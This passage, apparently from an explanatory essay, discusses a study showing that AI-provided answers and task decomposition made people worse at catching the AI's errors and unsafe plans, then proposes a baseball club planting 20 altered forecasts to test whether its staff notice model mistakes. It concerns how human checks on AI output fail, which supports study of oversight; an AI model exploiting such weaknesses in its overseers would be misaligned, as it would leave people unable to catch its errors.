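Shi and colleagues measured something close to this. On questions that one AI model got wrong, people working without help were right 36.7% of the time. Among people who first saw three possible answers from that model family, with reasons, the figure was 20.6%. A different kind of help, which split each task into parts, raised people's overall accuracy by two points while also reducing how many of the AI's errors they caught. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the oversight had improved. People using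 either kind of help also became worse at recognising unsafe plans. (The researchers did not assign people to the conditions at random, so some of these differences may have other causes.)

Both cases can be right about different checkers. A separate check is worthwhile only if the checkers really are independent, have time to look and can get a fault investigated. Their disagreement with the AI should usually prompt a second look rather than an automatic change. In the same study, the AI was right and people were wrong on 15.5% of items, so always siding with the people would have made the answers worse.

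A club can test within days how well its staff catch the model's errors. Before a draft meeting, an analyst could secretly alter 20 of the model's several hundred forecasts, for example by entering the wrong age or swapping two pitchers' velocities, and restore them before anyone made a pick. If the scouts and executives questioned only three of the 20, the club should not count on them to notice the model's real mistakes.
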